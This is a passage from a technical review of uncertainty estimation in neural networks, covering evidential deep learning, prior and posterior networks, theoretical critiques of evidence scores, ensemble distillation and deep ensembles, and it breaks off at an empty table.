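In this scheme, vacuity should flag inputs unlike anything in the training data, and dissonance should flag likely mix-ups between known classes. *Visualizing Uncertainty* (2026) illustrates a mix-up with an image that had a dissonance of 0.70 and a vacuity of 0.28. The network had found evidence only for "cat" and "dog". Dissonance was close to the total belief of 0.72, which means that the two classes shared that belief almost equally.

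Zhao and colleagues tested whether dissonance and vacuity are useful for different purposes, using classifiers that assign categories to linked items, such as scientific papers that cite each other. Dissonance detected wrong answers clearly better than vacuity. On three citation networks, a plain evidential classifier had AUROCs of 0.815, 0.736 and 0.690 with dissonance and 0.702, 0.649 and 0.626 with vacuity. Dissonance had a much smaller advantage over the entropy of an ordinary classifier's softmax probabilities, which had AUROCs of 0.796, 0.714 and 0.685. The comparison did not include MSP.

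On the citation networks, vacuity was the better score for detecting items from categories left out of training, but it did poorly on two networks of Amazon products. The plain evidential classifier's vacuity had AUROCs of 0.634 and 0.532 there, against 0.844 and 0.740 for an ordinary classifier's entropy. To fix this, Zhao's team computed a target amount of evidence for each item from nearby labelled items, with closer ones counting for more, and penalised the classifier for departing from the target. This penalty and their other changes to the classifier raised vacuity's AUROCs to 0.934 and 0.823. Removing only the distance-based target lowered the first figure to 0.640, so the classifier had not learned to recognise unfamiliar items from the labels alone.

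In *Continual Evidential Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), where a network learned its classes in several batches, vacuity also detected unfamiliar images much better than dissonance did. Dissonance tended to be higher on familiar images, as one would expect if conflict requires evidence. *Quantifying Classification Uncertainty using Regularized Evidential Neural Networks* (2019) reports that training the network to raise vacuity on unfamiliar examples improved detection, while a similar adjustment to dissonance alone made little difference.

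### Training with a penalty on misleading evidence

Sensoy's team built a Dirichlet network by replacing the softmax in an ordinary classifier with a rectified linear unit, which turns negative logits into zero evidence. Training labels give the correct class but not the amount of evidence in an image, so the loss has to train the network to output a sensible amount.

Let $y_k$ be 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The main part of the loss is the squared error that a list of probabilities drawn from the Dirichlet distribution would have on average:

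$$L = \sum_k (y_k - \hat p_k)^2 + \sum_k \frac{\hat p_k (1 - \hat p_k)}{S + 1}$$

The first sum is the error of the mean prediction, and the second is the variance around it. The team then added a third term, a penalty on misleading evidence. It removes the evidence for the correct class and measures how far the resulting Dirichlet distribution is from the flat one with no evidence. The distance is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The penalty's weight rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the training data, which leaves time to explore different patterns before the penalty pushes misclassified examples towards zero evidence.

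If the first of three classes is correct, the terms at full weight are:

| Evidence | Squared error | Variance | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (27, 0, 0) | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0 | 0.011 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0 | 0.833 |
| (9, 9, 9) | 0.667 | 0.022 | 2.201 | 2.889 |
| (0, 27, 0) | 1.807 | 0.004 | 4.111 | 5.922 |

Without the penalty, evidence of (9, 9, 9) would have a lower loss than no evidence (0.688 against 0.833), because extra evidence reduces the variance even when it doesn't favour any class. The penalty reverses this order and gives a confident mistake by far the highest loss.

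The penalty also affects dissonance, because it encourages the network to report ambiguity as missing evidence rather than conflicting evidence. Suppose the training set contains many copies of an ambiguous image, with each of the three labels on a third of them. By symmetry, each output's total loss is the same whichever label applies, so (0, 0, 0) still has a lower loss than (9, 9, 9). Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025), in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, describe high uncertainty at the boundaries between classes as an intended result of the penalty. That may encourage caution, but it blurs the distinction between the scores for missing and conflicting evidence.

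In the original experiments, the evidential network classified handwritten digits about as well as an ordinary one (99.3% against 99.4%). As the team rotated an image of a 1, the ordinary network classified it as a 2 and then a 5 with high probability, while the evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply after about 50 degrees. On images of letters, which were not in the training data, the evidential network's predictions were closer to maximum entropy than those of ensembles, dropout sampling and several Bayesian networks. For a fair comparison, the team scored every method by the entropy of its class probabilities, so the result supports the training method but doesn't show that vacuity is a better score than entropy.

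### Prior networks: training on unfamiliar examples

Training a network on unfamiliar inputs is a more direct way to teach it when to output no evidence. *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018) sets $\alpha_k = \exp(z_k)$, where $z_k$ is the logit, so the class probabilities equal the softmax probabilities. (A later section describes how researchers use the same formula to compute evidence from a language model's logits.) Adding a constant to every logit changes $S$ but not the softmax probabilities, so ordinary cross-entropy training does not push the network to make $S$ large for one input and small for another.

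Malinin and Gales trained the network with two targets. For a normal training example, the target is a sharp Dirichlet distribution centred near the correct class, whose parameters sum to a large total that the engineer chooses in advance. For an example from a different dataset, the target is the flat distribution with every parameter equal to 1. The loss is the average KL divergence from target to output for the first group plus the same average for the second.

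The method detected unfamiliar images well. A prior network trained on ten classes of small photographs distinguished such photographs from images of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.981 using MSP and 0.985 using differential entropy, which measures the spread of the Dirichlet distribution itself. An ordinary network using MSP had an AUROC of 0.901. The prior network was no better than the ordinary one at detecting wrong answers on the ten classes. MSP was the best score tested in both networks, with an AUROC of 0.922 in the prior network and 0.924 in the ordinary one.

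The small difference between MSP and differential entropy may reflect how distinct these classes are. When Malinin and Gales added heavy noise to images of digits, which made even familiar inputs hard to classify, the entropy of an ordinary network barely separated digits from characters of other alphabets (0.584). The prior network's differential entropy separated them far better (0.998). Although mutual information and differential entropy can agree in a simple example, this trained network's mutual information score fell to 0.223, so it usually ranked the unfamiliar characters as *less* suspect than the digits.

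An obvious weakness of prior networks is that they need unfamiliar examples for training. Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020) argue in *Posterior Network* that engineers rarely have such examples and that no finite set could represent everything unlike the training data. Nothing limits the evidence a prior network assigns to inputs unlike both the training data and the unfamiliar examples. In their tests, a digit classifier was trained with photographs of clothing as its unfamiliar examples. Its area under the precision-recall curve (another ranking measure on which 1 is perfect) was 1.000 for detecting clothing and 0.781 for detecting Japanese characters. The score for the characters was 0.091 when their pixel values ran from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, even though such images are further from the training data.

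### Posterior networks: a fixed budget of evidence

Charpentier's team limited the evidence by tying it to the number of training examples. A posterior network computes it in three steps:

1. An encoder network turns the input $x$ into a short list of numbers, $\mathbf{z}$.
2. For each class $c$, a normalizing flow, which is a flexible model of a probability density, estimates how densely that class's training examples cluster around $\mathbf{z}$.
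3. The network multiplies this density by the number of training examples in the class, $N_c$, to get the evidence: $e_c = N_c \, p(\mathbf{z} \mid c)$. Adding one gives the Dirichlet parameter, as before.

With 5,000 training examples of a class, a density of 0.002 gives evidence of 10, and a density of 0.000001 gives 0.005. A probability density integrates to one, so the evidence for a class integrates to $N_c$ over all possible $\mathbf{z}$. High evidence near the training examples therefore forces low evidence elsewhere, even though training includes no unfamiliar examples. Training minimises the expected cross-entropy, $\psi(S) - \psi(\alpha_y)$ for correct class $y$, with a small bonus for a spread-out Dirichlet distribution.

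Using total evidence, the posterior network scored 0.946 on the Japanese characters and 0.972 on the clothing, and 1.000 on both when the pixel values were out of range. On sensor readings from electric motors, with two classes held out as unfamiliar, it scored 0.887, against 0.506 for an ensemble's variance. Without the density model its score fell to 0.312, so the result depended mainly on the budget. However, the budget applies to $\mathbf{z}$, not to the input, so an unfamiliar image will still receive plenty of evidence if the encoder maps it to a place where training examples are dense.

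Total evidence beat MSP for the motors (0.887 against 0.729), but MSP did slightly better for a posterior network trained on ten classes of photographs and tested on house numbers (0.802 against 0.777). MSP can flag unfamiliar inputs on its own because the class probabilities return to $1/K$ each when evidence vanishes, which lowers MSP. However, a low MSP doesn't show whether missing evidence is the cause.

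### Evidence for numerical predictions

Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, extended the approach from classes to quantities such as distances. For each input the network outputs four numbers, $\gamma$, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which describe a distribution over the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of the answer. The prediction is $\gamma$, and the two kinds of uncertainty are

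$$V_{\text{aleatoric}} = \frac{\beta}{\alpha - 1}, \qquad V_{\text{epistemic}} = \frac{V_{\text{aleatoric}}}{\nu}$$

where $\nu$ is the number of imaginary observations behind the mean. The first is the expected value of $\sigma^2$, and the second is the variance of $\mu$. With $\alpha = 3$, $\beta = 4$ and $\nu = 10$, they are 2 and 0.2. The loss rewards a good fit and adds a penalty, $|y - \gamma|(2\nu + \alpha)$, that grows with both the error and the claimed evidence. On nine standard datasets the method matched or beat ensembles and dropout sampling on the likelihood of the correct answers, and it ran about three to four times as fast. But *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) cites a proof that the best solution to this loss is a degenerate distribution, one of several such results that the next section examines.

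### When zero evidence stops learning

An evidential classifier should report zero evidence for an example it doesn't recognise. During training this causes a problem, because the network may then be unable to learn from that example. Pandey and colleagues trace the cause with the chain rule. The signal that reaches logit $z_k$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_k} \cdot \frac{\partial e_k}{\partial z_k}$$

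With a rectified linear unit, the second factor is zero whenever the logit is negative, so an example whose logits are all negative has no effect on the weights. An ordinary softmax classifier doesn't have this problem because its signal is $p_k - y_k$, which is close to −1 for the correct class when the network is badly wrong.

Pandey's team demonstrated the stall on four handwritten digits. An ordinary network soon learned all four, but the evidential network assigned zero evidence to two of them within a few steps, and its training accuracy was still 50% after 100 steps. On photographs from 100 classes, an evidential network trained with the squared-error loss reached about 36% accuracy, nearly 40 percentage points below an ordinary network.

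Smoother functions reduce the problem but do not remove it. The softplus function, $e_k = \log(1 + \exp(z_k))$, and the exponential, $e_k = \exp(z_k)$, always give some evidence, but the signal still fades as evidence approaches zero. Pandey and colleagues prove that the exponential gives a stronger signal than softplus for negative logits, but the difference is at most a factor of two and disappears at very negative logits, where the stall is worst. At a logit of −5, the second factor in the equation is 0.0067 for both.

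Dropping the penalty on misleading evidence doesn't solve the problem either. Without it, the network's vacuity stayed low on images altered to cause errors. A stronger penalty raised vacuity on these images, but it also pushed more training examples towards zero evidence and reduced accuracy.

The team's remedy, GRED, adds a term to the loss that acts only when the correct class has a negative logit:

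$$L_{\text{cor}} = -u \, z_y \quad \text{if } z_y < 0$$

If the vacuity $u$ is treated as a fixed weight, this gives the correct logit a gradient of $-u$. The gradient is −1 at zero evidence, as in an ordinary classifier, and shrinks toward zero as the evidence increases.

GRED changed little for classifiers that had plenty of training data and already used the exponential function. Accuracy on the 100-class photographs rose from 75.76% to 76.00%. The effect was far greater when training data was scarce or the penalty was strong. With five training images per class, accuracy rose from 49% to 77%. In another test with a strong penalty, the standard network's accuracy fell to 34.3%, while GRED's was about 70%. The standard network had the lower calibration error in that test, 1.6% against 26.4%, because it gave nearly uniform probabilities and was rarely right.

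The evidence that GRED improves monitoring is weaker. On the half of the 100-class test images that each network scored as most reliable, accuracy was 96.40% with GRED and 96.54% without it. In the five-image setting, the AUROC for detecting house numbers rose from 0.633 to 0.882 under a moderate penalty, but Pandey and colleagues computed it from MSP. The gain shows that restoring the learning signal can improve a network's confidence scores, but it doesn't measure how much vacuity improves.

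## Whether evidence scores measure ignorance

Low total evidence is supposed to mean that the model has not learned enough about an input. If so, vacuity on familiar inputs should fall as the training set grows, because epistemic uncertainty is by definition the kind that more data removes. In *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) set two requirements based on this idea. Expected uncertainty should never rise as training examples accumulate, and with unlimited data the predicted distribution over class probabilities should concentrate entirely at the true ones. Several common evidential losses fail the second requirement, and a short calculation gives the exact amount of evidence that minimises them.

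### The evidence that minimises the loss

Maohao Shen, Jon Ryu and colleagues published the calculation in 2024, in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* Take one input with true class probabilities $\eta = (\eta_1, \dots, \eta_K)$. For each input the network outputs a Dirichlet distribution $Q$ over lists of class probabilities $\pi$. The loss has two parts: the expected cross-entropy, and a penalty with weight $\lambda$ for departing from a prior Dirichlet distribution with parameters $\alpha_0$, usually the flat one in which every parameter is 1. Averaged over the labels the input could have, the loss is

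$$L(Q) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim Q}\Big[-\sum_k \eta_k \log \pi_k\Big] + \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}\big(Q \,\|\, \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha_0)\big)$$

A Dirichlet density is a product of powers of the $\pi_k$, so its logarithm is a weighted sum of the $\log \pi_k$, and so is the cross-entropy. The two parts therefore merge into a single divergence:

$$L(Q) = \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}\big(Q \,\|\, \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha_0 + \eta/\lambda)\big) + \text{constant}$$

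The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best parameters are

$$\alpha^* = \alpha_0 + \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\eta$$

Evidence scores equal the prior plus a constant times the true class probabilities. The constant is the inverse of a penalty weight that the designer chooses before training.

Since the $\eta_k$ sum to one, a flat prior gives a total of $K + 1/\lambda$. With ten classes and a weight of $\lambda = 0.01$, the total is 110 and the vacuity is 10/110, or 0.09. With a weight of 0.1, the total is 20 and the vacuity is 0.5. Neither the total nor the vacuity depends on the amount of training data. The table shows the best output for a photograph that could have only one label.

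| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Parameters | Total | Vacuity | MSP | Expected entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11, then nine 1s | 20 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 1.49 |
| 0.01 | 101, then nine 1s | 110 | 0.09 | 0.918 | 0.43 |
| 0.0001 | 10,001, then nine 1s | 10,010 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.009 |

Expected entropy is supposed to measure aleatoric uncertainty, which is zero for this photograph. The expected entropy the network gives depends on $\lambda$ instead, so Shen and colleagues call both kinds of uncertainty spurious.

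The total doesn't depend on how ambiguous the input is either. With a weight of 0.01, a photograph equally likely to show a cat or a dog gets parameters of 51, 51 and eight 1s, which again sum to 110. At the optimum, every familiar input has the same vacuity, so a monitor could not use it to tell right answers from wrong ones. Real networks stop short of the optimum, so their vacuity still varies somewhat, but the pull toward a single value may partly explain why vacuity detected wrong answers less well than dissonance in the tests by Zhao and colleagues.

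### A comparison with counting

A coin-toss example shows how evidential training differs from Bayesian updating. With a flat prior, Bayesian updating gives Dirichlet parameters of (8, 4) after 7 heads in 10 tosses and (701, 301) after 700 heads in 1,000 tosses. The standard deviation of the estimated probability of heads falls from 0.13 to 0.014. Training with an evidential loss with a weight of 0.1 gives (8, 4) in both cases, because the result depends only on the share of heads.

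Bengs and colleagues attribute the difference to the penalty, which the loss applies to every training example instead of once to the whole dataset, so its influence does not shrink as the dataset grows. In the coin example, setting $\lambda$ to one divided by the number of tosses would restore the Bayesian answer. They consider a penalty that shrinks as the amount of data grows, but object that the designer would still be setting the uncertainty from outside. The right count is also unclear for photographs. A coin gives many observations of one probability, but each photograph usually appears once with one label, so someone has to assume how much the labels of similar photographs count as evidence about it.

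### Which losses the theorem covers

The formula above holds for the losses used in posterior networks, belief matching, and a later version of prior networks that reverses the direction of the KL divergence. Shen and colleagues show that these losses, though derived differently, are equivalent apart from an extra term in prior networks for unfamiliar examples. A posterior network multiplies a density by the number of training examples, but the result need not reflect the amount of data, because the encoder can pack the training examples more or less tightly and so adjust the density to bring the result closer to the total that minimises the loss.

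For a squared-error loss, the theorem's target also does not depend on the amount of data, but it has no simple formula. The loss in the theorem penalises all evidence, whereas the one Sensoy's team used exempts evidence for the correct class. With that exemption, the loss for an unambiguous image keeps falling as evidence for the correct class grows, so the vacuity that minimises the loss is zero, however few examples the network has seen. The theorem does not cover Fisher-EDL, a newer variant that weights the squared errors using the Dirichlet parameters.

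The theorem also assumes a network flexible enough to reach the minimum. It covers only inputs from the training distribution, so it doesn't determine how much evidence a classifier of apes and bears will output when shown a meerkat.

### Uncertainty that stays flat as data grows

Shen and colleagues tested this prediction by training evidential networks on datasets of different sizes and measuring the average mutual information score on held-out data. Accuracy rose with more data, but the score stayed almost constant and never approached zero. They saw the same pattern on an artificial problem with two-dimensional points. Changing $\lambda$ also changed the networks' estimates of aleatoric uncertainty, as the formula implies.

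Total evidence can be high even in a network that has learned almost nothing. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification*, describe this failure in a classifier with many classes and little training data. When they phased in the penalty too quickly, evidence grew without limit for all classes and accuracy fell to chance. Vacuity in such a network would be close to zero. The classifier's expected calibration error was also misleadingly low, as in the strong-penalty test of GRED.

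### Why the scores can still detect unfamiliar inputs

Evidence scores can still detect unfamiliar inputs well, as the previous section showed, because a monitor only has to rank these inputs below familiar ones. This can work even if the evidence has no meaning as a count. Training pulls the total for familiar inputs towards $K + 1/\lambda$, while an input with no evidence has a total of $K$. With ten classes and a penalty weight $\lambda$ of 0.1, these totals are 20 and 10. Reducing the weight to 0.0001 widens the gap, with totals of 10,010 and 10.

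Shen and colleagues tested four penalty weights between 0.0001 and 0.1 on networks trained on ten classes of photographs. They used four sets of unfamiliar images: house numbers, clothing, photographs from other classes, and corrupted copies of the original test images. The networks generally detected unfamiliar images better as the weight shrank. An engineer who tunes the weight for detection will therefore tend to choose a very small one. This drives the vacuity of familiar inputs towards zero, regardless of how much the network has learned about them.

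This makes an evidential network closely resemble an energy-based detector. Shen and colleagues define energy with a minus sign, unlike the formula given earlier, so a large total of Dirichlet parameters corresponds to a low energy. If the parameters are exponentials of the logits, the energy is minus the logarithm of the parameters' total. In 2020, Liu and colleagues proposed training an ordinary classifier so that familiar inputs have an energy below one target and unfamiliar inputs have an energy above another. Setting these targets to $-\log(1/\lambda)$ and $-\log K$ makes the two methods nearly the same. With ten classes and a weight $\lambda$ of 0.01, the targets are −4.6 and −2.3.

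If this reading is right, the choice of evidential loss should matter little. Shen and colleagues replaced the evidential loss with a plain squared error between the logarithms of the network's parameters and those of $\alpha_0 + y/\lambda$, where $y$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. The networks detected unfamiliar and ambiguous images about as well as before, so their performance in these tests didn't depend on the theory of Dirichlet distributions that had motivated the original losses.

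Unlike Liu's energy-based method, most evidential methods do not train on unfamiliar examples, so their losses do not keep evidence low away from the training data. On the two-dimensional points, belief matching could not distinguish regions with training data from regions without it. But on the ten-class photographs, its mutual information score had an average AUROC of 0.94 over the four unfamiliar sets.

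Adding a density model did not make evidence scores reliable for detecting unfamiliar images. In a posterior network restricted to two features, the density model assigned high uncertainty to empty regions as intended, but the encoder had placed unfamiliar images among the familiar ones. A successor, the natural posterior network, had an average AUROC of 0.20 with mutual information and 0.63 with differential entropy, although both scores were computed from the same Dirichlet distributions. By mutual information, unfamiliar images usually scored as less uncertain than familiar ones.

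### The limits of training on labels

Bengs and colleagues had earlier reached similar conclusions by a different argument, one step of which was wrong. They argued that without a penalty the best output is a spike after any number of examples, so the network always reports complete certainty. If the penalty is too large, the output never becomes a spike, even with unlimited data, and they claimed that if it is too small, the output is again a spike from the start.

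Shen and colleagues reject the last claim. The proofs set the differential entropy of a spike to 0, but the correct value is minus infinity. A distribution spread evenly over an interval of width $w$ has a differential entropy of $\log w$, which is −6.9 for a width of 0.001 and keeps falling as the interval narrows. A penalty on low entropy is therefore infinite for a perfect spike at any positive weight. With any such weight, the output does not become a spike as data accumulate, so the claim about large penalties also holds for small ones, and the separate claim about small penalties is wrong.

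In a simulation in the 2022 paper, uncertainty fell as the number of coin tosses grew. This doesn't count against the theorem, because the simulation appears to have minimised a different loss from the one in the paper's formula. The formula applies the penalty to every toss, so the width of the best distribution would depend on the share of heads but not on the number of tosses. In the simulation, with a weight of 0.1 and a fair coin, the entropy of the best distribution, measured over 1,000 bins, fell from 6.53 bits after 100 tosses to 4.87 bits after 1,000. That is a narrowing by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, which is what a penalty applied once to the whole dataset would produce.

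#### Whether another loss could work

In a follow-up, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, asked whether any loss could give a network a reason to report its epistemic uncertainty honestly. Cross-entropy does this for ordinary probabilities, because stating the true probabilities gives the lowest expected loss. Suppose a forecaster holds a belief $Q$ about the class probabilities $p$ but reports $\hat Q$. The expected loss is

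$$\mathbb{E}_{p \sim Q}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[L(\hat Q, y)\big] = \sum_k \bar p_k \, L(\hat Q, k)$$

where $\bar p$ is the mean of $Q$. The rest of $Q$ has dropped out. One person may be certain that a coin is fair, and another may have no idea of its bias, but both have a mean of (0.5, 0.5). Every possible report has the same expected loss for both of them, so no loss of this form can lead the first to report a spike and the second to report a flat distribution.

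The cause is that the training data contain labels but not class probabilities. Labels are drawn from the class probabilities, so a network can learn those probabilities from them. To learn a distribution *over* class probabilities in the same way, the network would need to observe lists of probabilities.

Shen and colleagues reply that the argument applies only to losses that compare the output with a label, not to those that measure its divergence from a target distribution. This reply holds for methods that can construct a meaningful target, but not for the common evidential losses, because their targets contain only a label, the prior and the penalty weight.

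#### Comparison with retraining

Critics of evidence scores need a standard for what the uncertainty should have been. In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) proposed one based on the predictions that many ordinary networks would make if each were trained on a newly drawn training set of the same size. The spread of these predictions for an input shows how much they depend on which data happened to be available. The team calls this spread the reference distribution but does not claim that it is the only true measure of epistemic uncertainty.

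They tested the idea on a problem with two classes and a single input number between 0 and 1, with training data only in the lower half. The true probability of the positive class varied between 0.5 and 0.9. They drew 100 training sets to estimate the reference distribution and compared its 95% intervals with those of evidential networks. Most evidential classifiers use a loss that averages the error over the Dirichlet distribution. With such losses and no penalty, the networks' intervals almost vanished, and in longer runs the parameters were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data. A penalty with a weight of 0.01 widened the intervals, but they still differed substantially from the reference, especially where there were no training data. No weight between 0 and 0.5 brought the networks' distribution close to the reference.

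The team describes the penalty as setting an "uncertainty budget". Training with a given $\lambda$ is equivalent to fixing the total uncertainty over all the training examples in advance, so if $\lambda$ is small enough, that total is too low to match the reference.

#### Numerical predictions

Evidential regression has a different problem, because its loss averages the predictions first and then measures the error. Jürgens and colleagues prove that many settings of the four outputs then give the same prediction. The earlier example had $\alpha = 3$, $\beta = 4$ and $\nu = 10$, and an epistemic variance of 0.2. Changing $\beta$ to 2.2 and $\nu$ to 1 raises the epistemic variance to 1.1 but leaves the predicted distribution of answers unchanged, so both settings fit the data equally well.

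The penalty used by Amini's team does distinguish between them, but not sensibly. It increases with the claimed number of observations $\nu$, so the loss keeps falling as $\nu$ shrinks towards zero and $\beta$ shrinks with it to preserve the prediction. With $\alpha$ held at 3, the aleatoric variance then approaches 0 and the epistemic variance approaches 2.2, however noisy the data are. Nis Meinert and colleagues had identified this kind of degenerate solution in earlier work. Shen and colleagues infer that the method's good results probably come from training that stops before reaching it.

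### Evidence as a heuristic

Some researchers accept the criticism but still use these methods. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026), in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, use evidential learning to estimate how relevant a search result is and how much its position affects clicks. They show that their own training objective is also highest when the predicted distributions are spikes. They justify the approach by citing an argument by Meinert's team that evidential learning is a useful heuristic and a reasonable proxy for uncertainty. In the paper's experiments, the model captured epistemic uncertainty about data it had not seen in training.

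Jürgens and colleagues also think that relative scores are enough for many tasks, including the detection of unfamiliar inputs. Evidence scores can be defended this way without disputing the theorem, but the defence depends on test results. It is reasonable for a monitor whose operators set the threshold on labelled data similar to the inputs it will receive, because they never need to interpret an absolute value, such as a vacuity of 0.3. But the natural posterior network's results show that even the ranking can fail, so operators would have to check it for each new method and each new kind of input.

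### Revised losses

Another response is to repair the loss that Sensoy's team introduced. In *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning*, Chen, Gao and Xu (2024) drop the variance term because that term pushes the distribution towards a spike. They also drop the penalty on misleading evidence because the penalty discards information about how much evidence there is. Their method, Re-EDL, minimises only the squared error of the mean prediction.

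They also replace the fixed starting count of one per class with an adjustable prior weight $W$, shared equally among the classes:

$$\alpha_k = e_k + \frac{W}{K}, \qquad u = \frac{W}{\sum_k e_k + W}$$

The usual scheme sets the prior weight $W$ equal to the number of classes $K$. With 100 classes and evidence of 20 for a single class, this gives that class a probability of 0.175 and a vacuity of 0.83. Reducing $W$ to 10 gives a probability of 0.67 and a vacuity of 0.33. The new probability may be more sensible, but vacuity also changes with $W$, which is another number the designer chooses.

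Re-EDL has no penalty weight, so the formula $\alpha_0 + \eta/\lambda$ no longer applies. But nothing in the new loss ties the total evidence to the amount of data. If an input is ambiguous among all the classes, many totals give the same mean and therefore the same loss. If an input has only one possible label, the loss keeps falling as evidence for that class grows. Chen and colleagues report strong benchmark results, including on tests with few examples, noisy data and video. Those results are a reason to use Re-EDL for detection, but they don't show that its evidence measures ignorance.

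### Borrowing uncertainty from an ensemble

Distillation, in which one network learns to imitate others, does address the theorem, because it replaces the labels with a better target. Engineers first train many ordinary networks, each of which gives a list of class probabilities for every training input. These lists are the data that labels alone could not provide. A single Dirichlet network then learns to make them likely by minimising

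$$-\sum_i \sum_j \log \mathrm{Dir}\big(p^{(j)}(x_i);\, \alpha(x_i)\big)$$

where $p^{(j)}(x_i)$ is the prediction of network $j$ for input $x_i$. If more data bring the networks into agreement, their lists cluster and the best-fitting Dirichlet distribution narrows. In use, the monitor needs only one pass through the final network.

Shen and colleagues compared three sources of predictions: 100 networks with different random starting weights, 100 passes through one network with dropout, and 100 networks each trained on a random 80% of the data. They proposed the third, which they call bootstrap distillation. Its uncertainty fell steadily towards zero as the training set grew, unlike that of the evidential methods. They give an informal argument for this but leave a full proof to later work.

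Detection improved too, though not everywhere. On the ten-class photographs, bootstrap distillation averaged an AUROC of 0.95 with mutual information, barely above belief matching at 0.94. The gap was larger on 100 classes. The network distilled from networks with different starting weights averaged 0.81 over the four unfamiliar sets with differential entropy, while no method trained directly on labels exceeded 0.71 with either score. Distilling dropout did much worse, averaging 0.59 on the 100 classes with mutual information, so imitation helps only if the imitated networks disagree in ways that separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones.

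The distilled network learns how much the bootstrap networks disagree on training inputs, so its output on unfamiliar inputs is still an extrapolation. The method also moves the ensemble's computation to training rather than eliminating it, and Shen and colleagues found that detection improved as they increased the number of bootstrap networks from 5 to 100.

Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki avoid the extrapolation by skipping the imitating network. For each new input, they run every member of an ensemble and fit a Dirichlet distribution directly to the predictions. If the members' probabilities for a class have mean $m$ and variance $v$, the matching total is

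$$S = \frac{m(1-m)}{v} - 1$$

With a mean of 0.7, the total is 20 when the standard deviation is 0.1 and 4.25 when it is 0.2. Evidence is then just another measure of how closely the members agree, and no penalty weight affects it. In their tests, withholding the predictions with the highest Dirichlet variance worked at least as well as doing the same with evidential networks. However, it requires running every member on every input, which is the computation that evidential networks were meant to avoid.

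## Variance among separately trained models

Running several networks on the same input takes a lot of computation, but it gives a monitor several answers to compare. If the networks choose different classes, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement doesn't show that they are right, because they may all have made the same mistake.

### The deep ensemble procedure

Committees of neural networks are older than deep learning. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) traces them to 1990, when Hansen and Salamon showed that a committee could outperform its members. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues turned the idea into a source of uncertainty scores with a short recipe:

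1. Choose one architecture and a loss that is lowest, on average, when the network outputs the true probabilities. Cross-entropy has this property, so an ordinary classifier needs no change.
2. Make $M$ copies with different random starting weights. The recommended default is five.
3. Train each copy separately on the whole training set, with the examples in a different random order.
4. For a new input, run every copy and average the class probabilities.
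5. Compute a score from the average (its MSP or entropy), from the spread around it, or from both.

For numerical predictions, each network outputs a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$. If the correct answer is $y$, the loss is

$$\frac{\log \sigma^2}{2} + \frac{(y - \mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

The first term penalises a large predicted variance, and the second penalises an error more heavily when the predicted variance is small. The original method also included optional training on slightly altered examples, which generally helped less in larger ensembles.

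Older ensemble methods usually trained each model on a random resample of the data. A resample of the same size, drawn with replacement, contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. "Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles" reported that resampling made its networks worse, and that random starting weights and shuffled data made them different enough from one another without it.

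In early tests on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the error rate fell from 22.2% with one network to 20.5% with two, 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten. The team also trained ensembles on handwritten digits and then showed them letters. As the team added networks, the entropy of the averaged prediction for letters rose much faster than it did with dropout sampling, which still gave confident predictions for some letters. The ensemble members agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1.

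In their 2026 review of uncertainty methods, Gillis and Trappenberg report that independent benchmarks in 2019 and 2020 confirmed that deep ensembles beat approximate Bayesian methods on accuracy, calibration and the detection of unfamiliar inputs. They add that the lead narrows once the individual members are properly calibrated. This is partly because the MSP of an averaged prediction can never exceed the average of the members' MSPs, so averaging automatically reduces overconfidence. Temperature scaling can do the same for a single network.

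### Splitting the uncertainty in two

Suppose one member predicts a mean of 2 with a variance of 0.5, and another predicts a mean of 4 with a variance of 1.5. Treating the ensemble as an equal mixture of the two, the expected square of the answer under member $m$ is $\sigma_m^2 + \mu_m^2$. Averaging this over the members and subtracting the square of the overall mean $\bar\mu$ gives the total variance:

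$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (\mu_m - \bar\mu)^2$$

Here the total is 1 + 1 = 2. The first term is the noise the members predict, which researchers usually interpret as aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the ensemble variance, which they usually interpret as epistemic uncertainty. On a simple curve-fitting problem, Lakshminarayanan's team found that the spread of five networks trained only to predict a mean, which leaves out the first term, was a worse measure of uncertainty than an estimate that included learned variances.

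For classification, the split has the same form as the one for Dirichlet networks, except that the crowd of classifiers now consists of real networks. If member $m$ gives class $k$ the probability $p_{mk}$, and $\bar p$ is the average prediction, then

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m) + I, \qquad I = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sum_k p_{mk} \log \frac{p_{mk}}{\bar p_k}$$

The mutual information score $I$ is the average KL divergence from the members' predictions to their mean.

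| Two members' predictions | Average | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Mutual information | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
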